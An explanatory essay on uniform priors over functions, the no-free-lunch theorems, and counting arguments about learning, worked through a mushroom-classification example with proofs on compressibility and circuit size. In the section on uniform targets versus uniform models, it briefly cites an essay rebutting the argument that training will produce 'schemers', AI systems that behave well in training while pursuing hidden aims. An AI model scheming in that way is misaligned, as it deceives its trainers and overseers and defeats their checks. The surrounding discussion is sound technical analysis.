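# Uniform priors over model behaviour and no-free-lunch arguments about learning

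## The argument and the terms it uses

A uniform prior over functions is a probability distribution that gives every possible input-output behaviour the same probability before any data come in. Almost all of the probability falls on behaviour without pattern, and the outputs for some inputs give no information about the outputs for others. The best-known related results are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. On their usual reading, these theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well on average across every possible problem.

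Some writers have applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses uniform averaging over all possible targets to argue that no notion of "general learning" holds independently of a particular range of tasks. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the theorems would make general intelligence "essentially futile", and treats this conflict with experience as a reason to doubt the assumption behind them. The implications for real systems depend on several steps that are easy to conflate, and on a few terms with exact meanings.

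### A small example

Suppose that someone wants to know which mushrooms are safe to eat, and describes each mushroom by ten yes/no features: whether the stem has a ring, whether the gills are white, and so on. Ten yes/no answers can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, and each combination is one input. For each input there is one correct output, "safe" or "not safe". (This supposes that the ten features settle the matter, which for real mushrooms they may not.)

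A **function** here is a complete table of 1,024 rows with one answer in each row. Since each row can hold either of two answers, there are 2^1024 such tables, or about 10^308. The textbook section *Limitations* gives the general form, in which m yes/no features allow 2^m inputs and 2^(2^m) functions. The set of all functions is the **behaviour space**, and each function is one possible complete behaviour of a model.

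One of the tables is the true one, called the **target function**. A learner, whether a person or a program, sees only part of it. This part is the **training data**, a sample of inputs with their correct outputs. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 of the 1,024 rows, a much larger share than in real problems, to keep the numbers small. Memorising those rows is easy, but **generalisation** means predicting correctly on the 24 inputs that were not in the training data. There are 2^24 = 16,777,216 functions that fit the training data, and they differ only on those 24 inputs.

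A **prior** is a probability distribution over the functions before the data arrive, and a **posterior** is the distribution after the data have done their work. Bayes' rule connects them. For a function f and data D,

P(f | D) = P(D | f) × P(f) / P(D).

With a uniform prior, P(f) is 1/2^1024 for every function. P(D | f), the probability of the data if f is the target, is 1 when the table f agrees with all 1,000 known rows and 0 when it does not. P(D) is the total prior probability of the functions that agree, which is 2^24/2^1024, or 1/2^1000. The data therefore rule out every function that disagrees with them and leave the rest equally probable, each with a posterior probability of 1/2^24.

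Most people would not treat the surviving functions as equal. If all 1,000 known mushrooms fit the rule "safe unless the gills are white", they would extend the rule to the other 24. All 16,777,216 functions fit the data equally well, so this preference must come from something other than the data. A learner's **inductive bias** is whatever makes it prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. "Bias" here does not imply error. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

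The **description length** of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. Writing out a table row by row takes 1,024 bits, one for each row, but the white-gills rule specifies every row in a few words. A function is structured if its shortest description is far shorter than its table, and unstructured otherwise. A **simplicity bias** is an inductive bias that gives more probability to functions with short descriptions.

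How complicated a rule is depends to some extent on the language used to describe it. *Limitations* has an example with three yes/no features, in which the rule "an odd number of the three hold" needs a big decision tree. Redescribing the same cases with three different features can make that rule a single feature, but one of the original features then becomes the complicated rule.

### Parameters and gradient descent

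Most current AI models are neural networks, which compute their outputs with a formula instead of looking them up in a table. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called **parameters** (most of which are called weights). It takes the input as a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple fixed curve, and repeats this through several layers until it reaches an output. A network for the mushroom problem might have ten inputs, one layer of twenty intermediate units and a single output, which makes 241 parameters. Any setting of those parameters determines an answer for each of the 1,024 inputs, and so specifies one function in the behaviour space. The usual way to find a good setting is **gradient descent**, which starts with random numbers. A program runs the network on training examples, which exclude the 24 unseen rows, and computes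 the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It then uses calculus to work out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. The common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

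### The steps

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A model's complete behaviour is one function from a finite behaviour space.
2. To someone who knows nothing about which function it is, every function is equally likely.
3. Almost all functions in the space are unstructured.
4. So a learner will probably not find a function that predicts unseen cases, and a developer will probably not produce a capable model.

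Step 1 is close to a definition, and it fits large systems as well as small ones. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text. It accepts a limited number of fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible inputs is finite. If one counts the model's most probable next fragment as its output, its whole behaviour is one very long table. Developers often let the program choose the next fragment partly at random. The table must then list probabilities, but a computer stores these to a limited precision, so the number of possible tables is still finite.

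Step 3 is a mathematical result that almost all functions are unstructured. It follows from counting, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions, and it holds whatever the world is like. Step 2 is needed to turn this count into a probability and conclude that a particular function is almost certainly unstructured.

Step 2 is an assumption. Its usual support is the **principle of indifference**, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them. Even with this support, the assumption could describe either what an ignorant person ought to believe or the real chances of different functions occurring in the world. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) discuss both readings and take Wolpert to have had something like the second in mind.

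Step 4 mixes the two kinds of claim. It assumes that capable behaviour belongs to the structured minority, which is plausible because a program that adds numbers correctly must follow a rule far shorter than a list of all sums. It also assumes that the function arises in the way the uniform prior describes. Given both premises, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. The second premise is a claim about the world, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is true.

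A **counting argument** is an inference from "most possibilities have property P" to "the actual outcome probably has P". Such arguments are also made outside AI. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges describes how creationists count the possible states of a protein, argue that only a tiny fraction function at all, and conclude that finding a working one at random is practically impossible.

### A uniform target or a uniform model

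The two halves of step 4 make different things uniform, and discussions of the subject do not always keep them apart.

In the half of the argument about learners, the target function is drawn uniformly from all possible functions, as if each of the 1,024 entries in the mushroom table had been set by a fair coin toss. For any of the 24 unseen mushrooms, half of the 16,777,216 targets that fit the mushrooms already seen give "safe" and half give "not safe", so either prediction is right half the time, however ingenious the learner is. This is the no-free-lunch situation. *Limitations* states that if all functions are equally likely to be the truth, no predictor is better than any other.

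The half of the argument about developers concerns the model that training produces. Here the target may be as simple as the white-gills rule. The supposed problem is the training, which on this view amounts to drawing one function at random from those that fit the data. Such a draw would have a 1 in 16,777,216 chance of producing the exact target, and on average it would get half of the unseen mushrooms wrong.

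Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate the two cases with two statisticians in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A Bayesian statistician starts with a uniform prior over all functions and, after seeing the data, still finds every possible output at an unseen input equally probable. A frequentist statistician draws a hypothesis uniformly from the functions that fit the data and tests it on held-out examples, where it almost certainly fails. Neither statistician generalises, but different evidence bears on their assumptions. Regularity in nature counts against a uniform target, but it does not show that training avoids functions that fit the data and generalise badly. Showing that requires studying what gradient descent does, and no discovery about gradient descent would help if the target really were random.

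The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives a clear example of the argument about models, applied to overfitting, where a model matches its training data but fails on new cases. The argument is that a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on unseen inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to select one of them. The argument does not require a random target. The essay offers it as a parody, aimed at the claim that training will tend to produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training while pursuing hidden aims of their own.

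### Why forecasters care

Anyone who forecasts AI progress with probabilities starts from a prior, and an extreme prior can outweigh all later evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster takes the counting literally and gives capable AI a prior probability of 10^-300. An observation that is a million times more probable if capable AI is coming than if it isn't raises this to about 10^-294. It would take fifty independent observations of that strength to bring the odds to even. A forecaster with this prior could disregard practically any trend in test scores, costs or computing power, and no realistic amount of evidence would correct the prior if it were wrong.

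Published forecasts have put their priors on other quantities. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the framework treats each calendar year as one trial at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses the probability of success in the first year of AI research, called the first-trial probability, and a number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly the estimate changes. For example, with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, fifty years without AGI lower the estimate for the following year only to 1 in 350.

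Davidson also tried Laplace's rule of succession, which amounts to a first-trial probability of one half, and found "severe problems" with it. So the starting point matters a good deal here too. But this prior is over yearly rates of success, not functions, and the calculation doesn't involve numbers like 10^308.

### Hume's problem of induction

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the worry about unseen cases in 1739 and restated it in 1748. He asked what entitles anyone to conclude that the next loaf of bread will nourish them because past loaves have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which the encyclopedia calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning cannot establish this principle because, as Hume wrote in *Sceptical Doubts concerning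 the Operations of the Understanding*, "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will be like the past. Hume did not advise people to stop making such inferences, which he attributed to custom or habit.

The 24 unseen mushrooms raise the same problem as the next loaf. Each of the 16,777,216 ways of completing the table is free of contradiction, and the 1,000 known rows do not favour any of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore read the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of the first half of Hume's dilemma, which concerns pure reasoning. According to the theorems, every learning method does badly in some possible situations.

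Hume held that an irregular continuation is possible. The uniform prior goes further and makes each irregular continuation exactly as probable as the regular one. The logician George Boole described the effect in 1854, in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite. If every ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others, the colours of the balls already drawn are no evidence about the colours of the rest.

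The word "uniform" can mislead because it has nearly opposite meanings in the two discussions. Hume's uniformity of nature is regularity, the sameness of past and future. A uniform distribution over functions corresponds to a world with no regularity to find. Sterkenburg and Grünwald remark in a footnote that it therefore corresponds to the assumption that nature is not uniform in Hume's sense.

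## Why almost every function in a large finite space looks random

Several proofs support step 3 of the argument, that almost all functions in a large behaviour space are unstructured, but they use different definitions of "unstructured". A function may count as unstructured if it agrees with a given target no more often than coin flips would, if it has no description much shorter than its own table, or if only a very large circuit can compute it. Nearly all functions in a large space meet each of these definitions. A particular function can still be unstructured by one definition and orderly by another, so anyone who argues from the proportion of unstructured functions has to specify which definition they are using.

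### Agreement with a fixed target

Let the target be any function on the mushroom table's n = 1,024 rows, such as the white-gills rule. Drawing a second function uniformly amounts to tossing a fair coin for each row. Each toss matches the target with probability one half, whether the target's answer for that row is "safe" or "not safe". The expected number of matches is therefore 512 for any target, simple or patternless.

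An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the number of matches is likely to stray from this average. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, which covers any sum of independent random quantities that stay within fixed limits. For fair yes/no matches it reduces to

P(agreement on a share of at least 1/2 + e of the inputs) ≤ exp(−2ne²),

where e is the excess over one half and exp(x) means 2.718... raised to the power x.

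To prove this case, let the surplus be the number of matching rows minus n/2, so that each row adds +1/2 if the coin matches the target and −1/2 if it does not. Because the rows are independent, the average of exp(s × surplus) over all functions, for any positive number s, is a product of n equal factors. Each factor is (exp(s/2) + exp(−s/2))/2, which is at most exp(s²/8), so the average is at most exp(ns²/8). Every function whose surplus is at least ne has a value of at least exp(sne). The share of such functions is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − sne), since a larger share would make the average exceed its bound. Setting s = 4e minimizes this expression and gives exp(−2ne²).

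For the mushroom table, the probability of agreement on 60% or more of the rows (e = 0.1) is at most exp(−20.48), or about 1.3 in a billion. The exact probability is under one in ten billion. For agreement on 90% or more (e = 0.4), the bound is exp(−327.68), which is below 10^-142. Applied in both directions, the inequality implies that at least 98.8% of all functions agree with the target on between 45% and 55% of the rows. With k possible outputs instead of two, a uniformly drawn function matches the target on about one input in k, and the same formula bounds the probability that agreement exceeds 1/k by e or more.

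"Unstructured" here describes a function's relation to a target chosen beforehand, not the function alone. The rule "safe if an odd number of the ten features hold" is completely regular, yet it agrees with the white-gills rule on exactly 512 rows, as badly as a typical random table does. A patternless table would match perfectly if it were itself the target. So Hoeffding's bound shows that a randomly drawn model would almost certainly be useless for a given task, but not that its behaviour lacks a pattern.

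### Tables with no short description

Description length applies to the function itself, written out as a string of 1,024 bits. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) contrast a string of 1,000,000 ones with a record of 1,000,000 coin tosses. The phrase "one million ones" fully describes the first string, while the second would probably need a description of about a million bits.

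The number of strings with short descriptions is limited by the number of short descriptions. A program is a string of bits, and there are 2^L − 1 strings shorter than L bits: one of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on. A program more than c bits shorter than an n-bit table has fewer than n − c bits, so there are at most 2^(n−c) − 1 such programs. Each program prints at most one table, so less than a 2^-c fraction of the 2^n tables have a description more than c bits shorter than the table itself.

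*New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the first few cases of this count. Among strings of any given length, at least one has no description shorter than itself, at least half have none more than one bit shorter, and at least three quarters have none more than two bits shorter. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible mushroom tables have a description that saves more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in 10^30 have one that saves more than 100.

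Shen (2015) poses a puzzle in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that uses the same counting argument. A software company advertises a program that compresses every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its original size, and the reader is asked why not to buy it. There are far fewer short files than long ones, so the program would have to compress some pairs of different files to the same file, and it could not restore both. Real compression programs shrink the files people actually have, which contain regularities, but fail on nearly all possible files.

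The count does not depend on the programming language. In any language a program has at most one output, so there can be no more compressible tables than short programs. The language does affect which tables are compressible, but Shen derives a limit on this effect. A program written in language V can run on a machine that runs only language U if it is preceded by an interpreter for V written in U. Switching languages therefore lengthens the shortest description by at most the length of the interpreter. Such interpreters exist for all general-purpose systems, among which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) includes Python, the typesetting system TeX and the game Minecraft. However, an interpreter can easily take up thousands of bits, which is more than the whole mushroom table. For any given 1,024-bit table, someone could design a language that describes it in one bit.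 The interpreter's length hardly matters for a table with billions of rows.

The count also covers models that follow a simple rule most of the time. If a table agrees with a rule on at least 90% of its 1,024 rows, the rule and a list of at most 102 exceptions specify the whole table. There are fewer than 2^101 rules with descriptions of up to 100 bits, and fewer than 2^481 ways to choose the exceptions. So at most 2^582 of the 2^1024 tables agree this closely with some rule of that length. Almost all functions are far from every simple rule, as well as from any particular target.

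None of this identifies a particular patternless table. For any number k, a program could search through proofs until it finds a string that provably has no description of k bits or fewer, and then print that string. The program and k together describe the string. Writing down k takes only about log2 k bits, so for large k this description is much shorter than k bits, which contradicts the proof. As a result, Shen points out, if someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results, the shortest description of the record is almost certainly longer than 100,000 bits, but no proof in the usual formal systems of arithmetic or set theory can establish this.

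A string can also look random but be highly structured, as measured by description length. The first million binary digits of π have no visible pattern, but a short program prints them all.

### Functions that need large circuits

Description length ignores how long a program takes to run. Circuit size is a closer measure of the work of computing. A circuit consists of gates, each of which performs one elementary operation: AND (yes if both inputs are yes), OR (yes if at least one is) or NOT (reverses its input). The circuit's inputs are the features and their opposites, such as "white gills" and "no white gills". The white-gills rule needs no gates, and 35 gates are enough for the rule about an odd number of features.

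In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that nearly all functions of m yes/no features need on the order of 2^m/m gates (usually written 2^n/n, with n as the number of features). Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, traces the method to a 1942 paper by Shannon and John Riordan. He describes it as counting the functions that a given number of operations can compute and comparing that count with the number of all functions.

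The mushroom table has m = 10 features, and 2^10/10 is about 102. Counting the ways to wire a circuit with 102 gates gives an upper limit on how many functions such circuits can compute. Each gate is one of three types and draws its inputs from 121 possible sources, which are the other 101 gates, the ten features and their ten opposites. There are 7,260 pairs of sources, so each gate has at most 3 × 7,260 = 21,780 options. For 102 gates this gives at most 21,780^102 wiring plans, or about 2^1470. Many of these are duplicates, because renumbering the gates changes the plan but not the function. Dividing by the 102! ways to number the gates, about 2^538, leaves at most about 2^932 functions. Since there are 2^1024 functions in all, fewer than one in 10^27 has a circuit with 102 gates or fewer.

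The same counting gives the general formula. In a circuit with t gates, specifying each gate's two inputs takes roughly 2 × log2 t bits, but renumbering the gates doesn't change what the circuit computes, which saves about log2 t bits per gate. The circuit therefore carries about t × log2 t bits. A table for m features carries 2^m bits, and most tables need all of them, so computing most tables takes a circuit with about 2^m/m gates.

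The choice of gates makes little difference. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the theorem for any set of gates with at most two inputs each. For any small ε, at least a share 1 − ε of all functions need 2^m/m gates, minus a correction that becomes negligible in comparison as m grows. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that every function can be computed with only slightly more than 2^m/m gates, and Jukna reports that the excess shrinks towards zero as a proportion of 2^m/m. A typical function therefore needs almost as many gates as the hardest one.

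With 300 yes/no features, 2^m/m is about 7 × 10^87, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No neural network that anyone could build computes a typical function of that many features. Even a black-and-white picture of 18 by 18 pixels has more, with 324.

A function with a small circuit also has a short description, because a list of the circuit's gates and connections specifies the function's table. But a function with a short description can need a large circuit. An example is "the first table, in numerical order, that no circuit with fewer than 2^m/(2m) gates can compute". For large m this phrase is tiny compared with the table, and a program could in principle find the table by trying every circuit, yet the function needs at least 2^m/(2m) gates. Neither Shannon's proof nor the count of programs produces an example that anyone would meet in practice. In 2012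 Jukna wrote that nobody had yet proved, for any specific function of the kind researchers study, that its circuits must grow faster than in proportion to the number of features.

### Larger spaces and gas in a room

In small spaces, functions' agreement with a given target is only weakly concentrated around 50%. Three yes/no features give eight inputs and 256 functions, and 93 of those functions (36%) agree with the target on at least 60% of the inputs. With ten features, that share is below 1.3 in a billion. With twenty features and about a million inputs, it is below 10^-9,107.

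Chance deviations partly cancel, so the typical gap between the number of matches and n/2 is about half the square root of n, which grows much more slowly than n. For 1,024 inputs, the gap is 16 rows, or 1.6% of the table. For a million inputs, it is about 500 rows, or 0.05%. As the table grows, the distance between the average and any fixed percentage above 50% becomes a larger multiple of the typical gap.

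At any table size, fewer than 1 in 1,024 tables have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the table itself. The share with a description at least 10% shorter falls steeply as tables get larger. It is below 2 × 10^-31 for tables the size of the mushroom table, and below 10^-31,565 for tables with twenty features.

Gas in a room behaves in the same way. If each molecule is equally likely to be in the left or right half of the room, independently of the others, then ten molecules are all in the left half one time in 1,024. An ordinary room holds about 10^27 molecules. By Hoeffding's bound, the probability that the left half contains more than 50.0001% of them is at most exp(−2 × 10^15). A random arrangement is almost always close to even because nearly all possible arrangements are, not because any force pushes the molecules towards an even spread.

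Under a uniform distribution, the white-gills table is exactly as probable as any one patternless table. Patternless tables together have most of the probability only because there are so many more of them.

### What the counts leave open

These results are all about shares of functions. Turning them into probabilities requires step 2 of the argument, which assumes that every function is equally likely. The corresponding assumption usually holds for gas in a room, because the molecules collide and mix. But counting arrangements gives the wrong answer just after someone opens a cylinder of gas in one corner. Most of that gas is still in the corner, even though evenly spread arrangements outnumber the others by as much as before.

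Counting functions does not identify a comparable mixing process for the functions that people want to learn, or for those that training produces. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that assuming uniform sampling "subtly selects" incompressible data, which they describe as rare in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about evolution. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions with small circuits would turn up more often than others in a realistic starting population.

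Drawing mechanisms at random can give extremely different results from drawing tables at random. Suppose a machine wires up 50 gates at random and uses the resulting circuit to classify mushrooms. The circuit computes one of the same 2^1024 functions, but always one that 50 gates or fewer can compute. A uniform draw would pick such a function with probability less than 1 in 10^27.

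## What can be learned from a uniform prior over functions

For each unseen mushroom, half of the 16,777,216 targets that fit the known mushrooms give "safe" and half give "not safe". The same even split occurs in every finite behaviour space, and a short counting argument proves it.

Suppose there are n inputs and k possible outputs, which makes k^n functions, and a learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs. A function that fits these observations has no freedom on the m known inputs and k options on each of the other n − m, so k^(n−m) functions remain. Now take any unseen input and any output y. The functions that fit the data and also give y at that input still have k options on each of the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs, so there are k^(n−m−1) of them, whichever output y is. Under a uniform prior the remaining functions are all equally probable, and the posterior probability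 of y is

k^(n−m−1) / k^(n−m) = 1/k,

which is what it was before the data arrived.

The proof holds for any observed outputs and any m smaller than n. By the same counting argument, every combination of outputs on r unseen inputs has probability 1/k^r. So the learner cannot detect even a rough tendency. After 1,000 safe mushrooms in a row, the expected number of safe ones among the other 24 is still 12.

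### Three observations on 19 inputs

Ebtekar and colleagues work through a case with n = k = 19. The inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round from 18 to 0, as hours do on a clock. The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). In total, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit these observations, and 19^15 of them (about 15 quintillion) give each of the 19 possible values of f(0).

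Most people would guess 0, because the function f1(x) = x fits all three observations. But so does

f2(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11),

because the added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. At 0 the product is −352, which wraps round to 9, so f2(0) = 9.

Ruling out patternless functions can still leave f(0) completely open. Suppose the learner has a uniform prior over only the polynomials up to the third degree, of which there are 19^4 = 130,321. Nineteen of them fit the observations, one for each multiple of the product that can be added to x. Each gives a different value at 0, so all nineteen values remain equally likely. A fourth observation would determine the whole function under this prior, but only its own row under a uniform prior over all functions.

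With a smaller family, three observations are enough to identify one function. Of the 361 straight lines of the form a·x + b, only f1 fits, so a learner restricted to straight lines predicts f(0) = 0. There are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a·x + b, and only f2 fits, so a learner restricted to this family predicts 9. Each learner gets every unseen input right if the target belongs to its own family, but gets most of them wrong if the target is the function the other learner chose.

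Ebtekar and colleagues contrived the family of cubics, building it from f2 after choosing the observations. Still, they point out that the two families have the same formal standing. As with the white-gills rule, a preference for the simpler pattern cannot come from the observations.

### Earlier problems and natural selection

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting proof also applies to learning across problems, which researchers call meta-learning. Under a uniform prior, then, a learner cannot acquire a preference for simple rules from their success on earlier problems. Suppose a learner faces N prediction problems in turn and sees the complete target function for each of the first m. The proof applies if each problem's number is treated as an input and its whole target function as a single output. There are then N inputs and k^n possible outputs, and each of the k^n functions is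 equally probable as the next target. A forager who had seen the full mushroom tables of fifty countries, and found the white-gills rule in every one, would still give that rule a probability of 1/2^1024 in the fifty-first.

This result requires a uniform prior over entire sequences of functions, not just a uniform prior for each problem separately. If one table were drawn uniformly and used in every country, each country's table would be uniformly distributed, but anyone who learned the first country's table would know all the others.

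Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether natural selection can accumulate knowledge from nothing. An infinite population of creatures lives in the world of 19 inputs. Each creature's genes make it compute one fixed function, and there are no mutations, because an infinite population already contains every variant. Each day, all the creatures face the same input x, and only those that output x survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors would pass those three tests again.

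If the initial population contained every function in equal proportions, 18 out of every 19 survivors would die when given a new input on day four, the same death rate as on day one. Selection, like Bayes' rule, only removes the functions that disagree with the data. The creatures can get better at inputs they have never seen only if some functions were more common than others at the start.

### Wolpert's theorem

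The counting proof describes what someone with a uniform prior should believe. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, instead compared learning algorithms, including those that use no prior. A learning algorithm here is any rule, possibly randomised, that turns a training set into a hypothesis about the target. To separate generalisation from memory, Wolpert measured off-training-set error, the average loss on inputs that do not occur in the training data. Wolpert and William Macready published a counterpart for search and optimisation in 1997.

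Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, restates the theorem for finite sets of inputs and outputs. Let c be the off-training-set error, f the target and m the size of the training set. Then the sum over all targets

Σ_f P(c | f, m)

is the same for every learning algorithm. Dividing the sum by the number of targets gives the average, so all algorithms have the same average error. They also have the same spread of errors, because the equality holds for each possible value of c.

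When there are two possible outputs and the error is the share of wrong predictions on unseen inputs, a short proof shows that every learner has the same average error over all targets. For any fixed set of training inputs, each target has a partner that agrees with it on those inputs and disagrees on all the others. Both targets produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same predictions for both. If it is wrong on a share e of the unseen inputs for one target, it is wrong on a share 1 − e for the other. The average error over each pair is therefore one half, and so is the average over all targets.

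Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which someone predicts each morning whether the day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are 2^3 = 8 possible histories. A prediction rule must cover seven situations (no previous days, two possible outcomes of one day, four possible outcomes of two days), so there are 2^7 = 128 rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history, so "today will be like yesterday" has the same overall record as "today will be the opposite of yesterday".

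The theorem depends on two conditions, one on the loss function and one on the data. The loss function has to be what Wolpert calls homogeneous, meaning that every prediction has the same set of losses across all possible true outputs. Counting mistakes meets this condition, because any prediction is right for one true output and wrong for the other k − 1. Squared error does not meet it. If the outputs are ratings from 1 to 5, for example, a prediction of 3 has an average squared error of 2 over the five possible true ratings, while a prediction of 1 has an average of 6. So always answering 3 beats always answering 1 when averaged over all targets. This advantage involves no learning, since neither method uses the data.

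The condition on the data is that the recorded outputs may depend on the target only through its values at the sampled inputs. The records may contain random errors. The condition would fail if a clerk sometimes copied an answer from a neighbouring row outside the sample, because the training data would then contain information about an unseen input.

Wolpert's best-known illustration concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. The user holds back part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation follows the same procedure but picks the one that does worst. The theorem implies that the two methods have the same average off-training-set error.

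Wolpert gives a case in which cross-validation and anti-cross-validation differ as much as possible. They choose between two methods, one that predicts the most common output in the training data for every unseen input and one that predicts the least common. If the target gives the same output everywhere, cross-validation picks the first method and is always right, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and is always wrong. Both have an average accuracy of one half over all targets, so anti-cross-validation must do better than chance on some other targets.

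### The worst-case theorem

Textbooks often use the name "no-free-lunch theorem" for a different result, which involves no average over targets. The version in *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014) concerns yes/no outputs. For any learning algorithm and any sample size m smaller than half the number of inputs, there is a probability distribution over inputs and their correct outputs under which some function makes no errors but the algorithm often does. Specifically, given m examples drawn from that distribution, the algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the theorem so that a computer can check every step of the proof.

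The proof uses only 2m of the inputs, each equally likely to be drawn. A separate fair coin flip decides the correct output for each one. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of these inputs unseen, and on each unseen input the learner is wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is an average over all 2^(2m) possible outcomes of the coin flips, so at least one outcome gives a target function on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.

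The learner's expected error on this target, over random samples, is at least 1/4. Let p be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in all others, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8. Solving for p gives p ≥ 1/7.

This argument uses a uniform distribution over functions only to show that a bad target exists. The theorem does not assume that any target is likely. The bad target depends on the learner, and another learner can do perfectly on it, for instance one that always outputs that target regardless of the data.

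The restriction on sample size matters in small problems. The theorem does not apply to someone who knows 1,000 of the 1,024 mushrooms. The error here counts all inputs, including those already seen, so memorising the known rows keeps it to at most 24 in 1,024, or 2.3%. With 300 yes/no features, half the number of inputs is about 10^90, so the theorem applies to any sample that anyone could collect.

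### Average targets, all targets and actual targets

People cite these theorems in support of three claims, which are easy to run together:

- No learner does better than any other on average over all targets.
- No learner succeeds on every target.
- No learner succeeds on the targets that actually occur.

Wolpert proved the claim about averages for off-training-set error, under the conditions above. The textbook theorem establishes the claim about every target for samples that cover less than half the inputs. The claim about actual targets is not a theorem, and it does not follow from the other two because neither includes a premise about which targets occur.

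The claim about averages is also stronger than the claim about every target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on computable methods for predicting infinite sequences of bits. For each such method, another succeeds wherever it does and in some further situations, so no method is best, but some are strictly better than others.

The mushroom table shows that a fixed average over all targets barely limits how well a learner can do on the targets that actually occur. There are 20 rules that depend on a single feature, such as "safe unless the gills are white" and its opposite. Any two of them differ on at least 512 rows, so if the target is one of the 20, a sample of 1,000 rows is enough to identify it. A learner that follows a single-feature rule whenever one fits the sample will then make no mistakes on the unseen mushrooms. By Wolpert's theorem, it must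 do worse than chance on average over the remaining targets. But there are about 10^308 of those, so its average error on them exceeds one half by less than 10^-307. The theorem would still hold if every target that actually occurred were a single-feature rule, in which case this learner would always succeed.

For the same reason, the theorems do not rule out one practical method consistently beating another. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) discusses the common remark that, because of the theorem, gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) cannot always be better than neural networks. Its author doubts that such strict rankings are common among widely used methods, but knows of no theoretical reason why they could not exist in a setting where learning is possible at all.

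### Guarantees for restricted classes

Learning theorists prove that certain learners work well, and many of their proofs assume nothing about the target. Consider a larger mushroom problem with 40 yes/no features and a million examples, drawn at random from the 2^40 (about a trillion) possible inputs. There are now 80 single-feature rules. The learner picks whichever of them makes the fewest mistakes on the examples, a method called empirical risk minimisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a bound on how far this method can fall short. On average over random samples, its error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

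√(ln K / 2m),

where K is the number of rules in the class, m is the number of examples and ln is the natural logarithm. For 80 rules and a million examples the bound is 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. It holds for every target. By the same proof, a perverse learner that picks the rule with the *most* mistakes ends up within 0.15 points of the worst rule in the class.

This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, according to which both learners have an average error of one half. The different measures of error explain almost none of this apparent contradiction. The bound applies to error on all inputs and Wolpert's theorem to error on unseen inputs only, but a million examples cover so little of a trillion inputs that the two expected errors differ by less than one in a million here.

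Sterkenburg and Grünwald's explanation is that the class of rules is nearly always useless under a uniform prior. If the target is drawn uniformly at random, each of the 80 rules is almost certain to be wrong on very nearly half of the inputs. The best rule is about as useless as the worst, so both learners are wrong about half the time, as both the bound and the theorem require. If the target is instead the white-gills rule, the sensible learner has an error of almost exactly 0% and the perverse learner has an error of almost exactly 100%.

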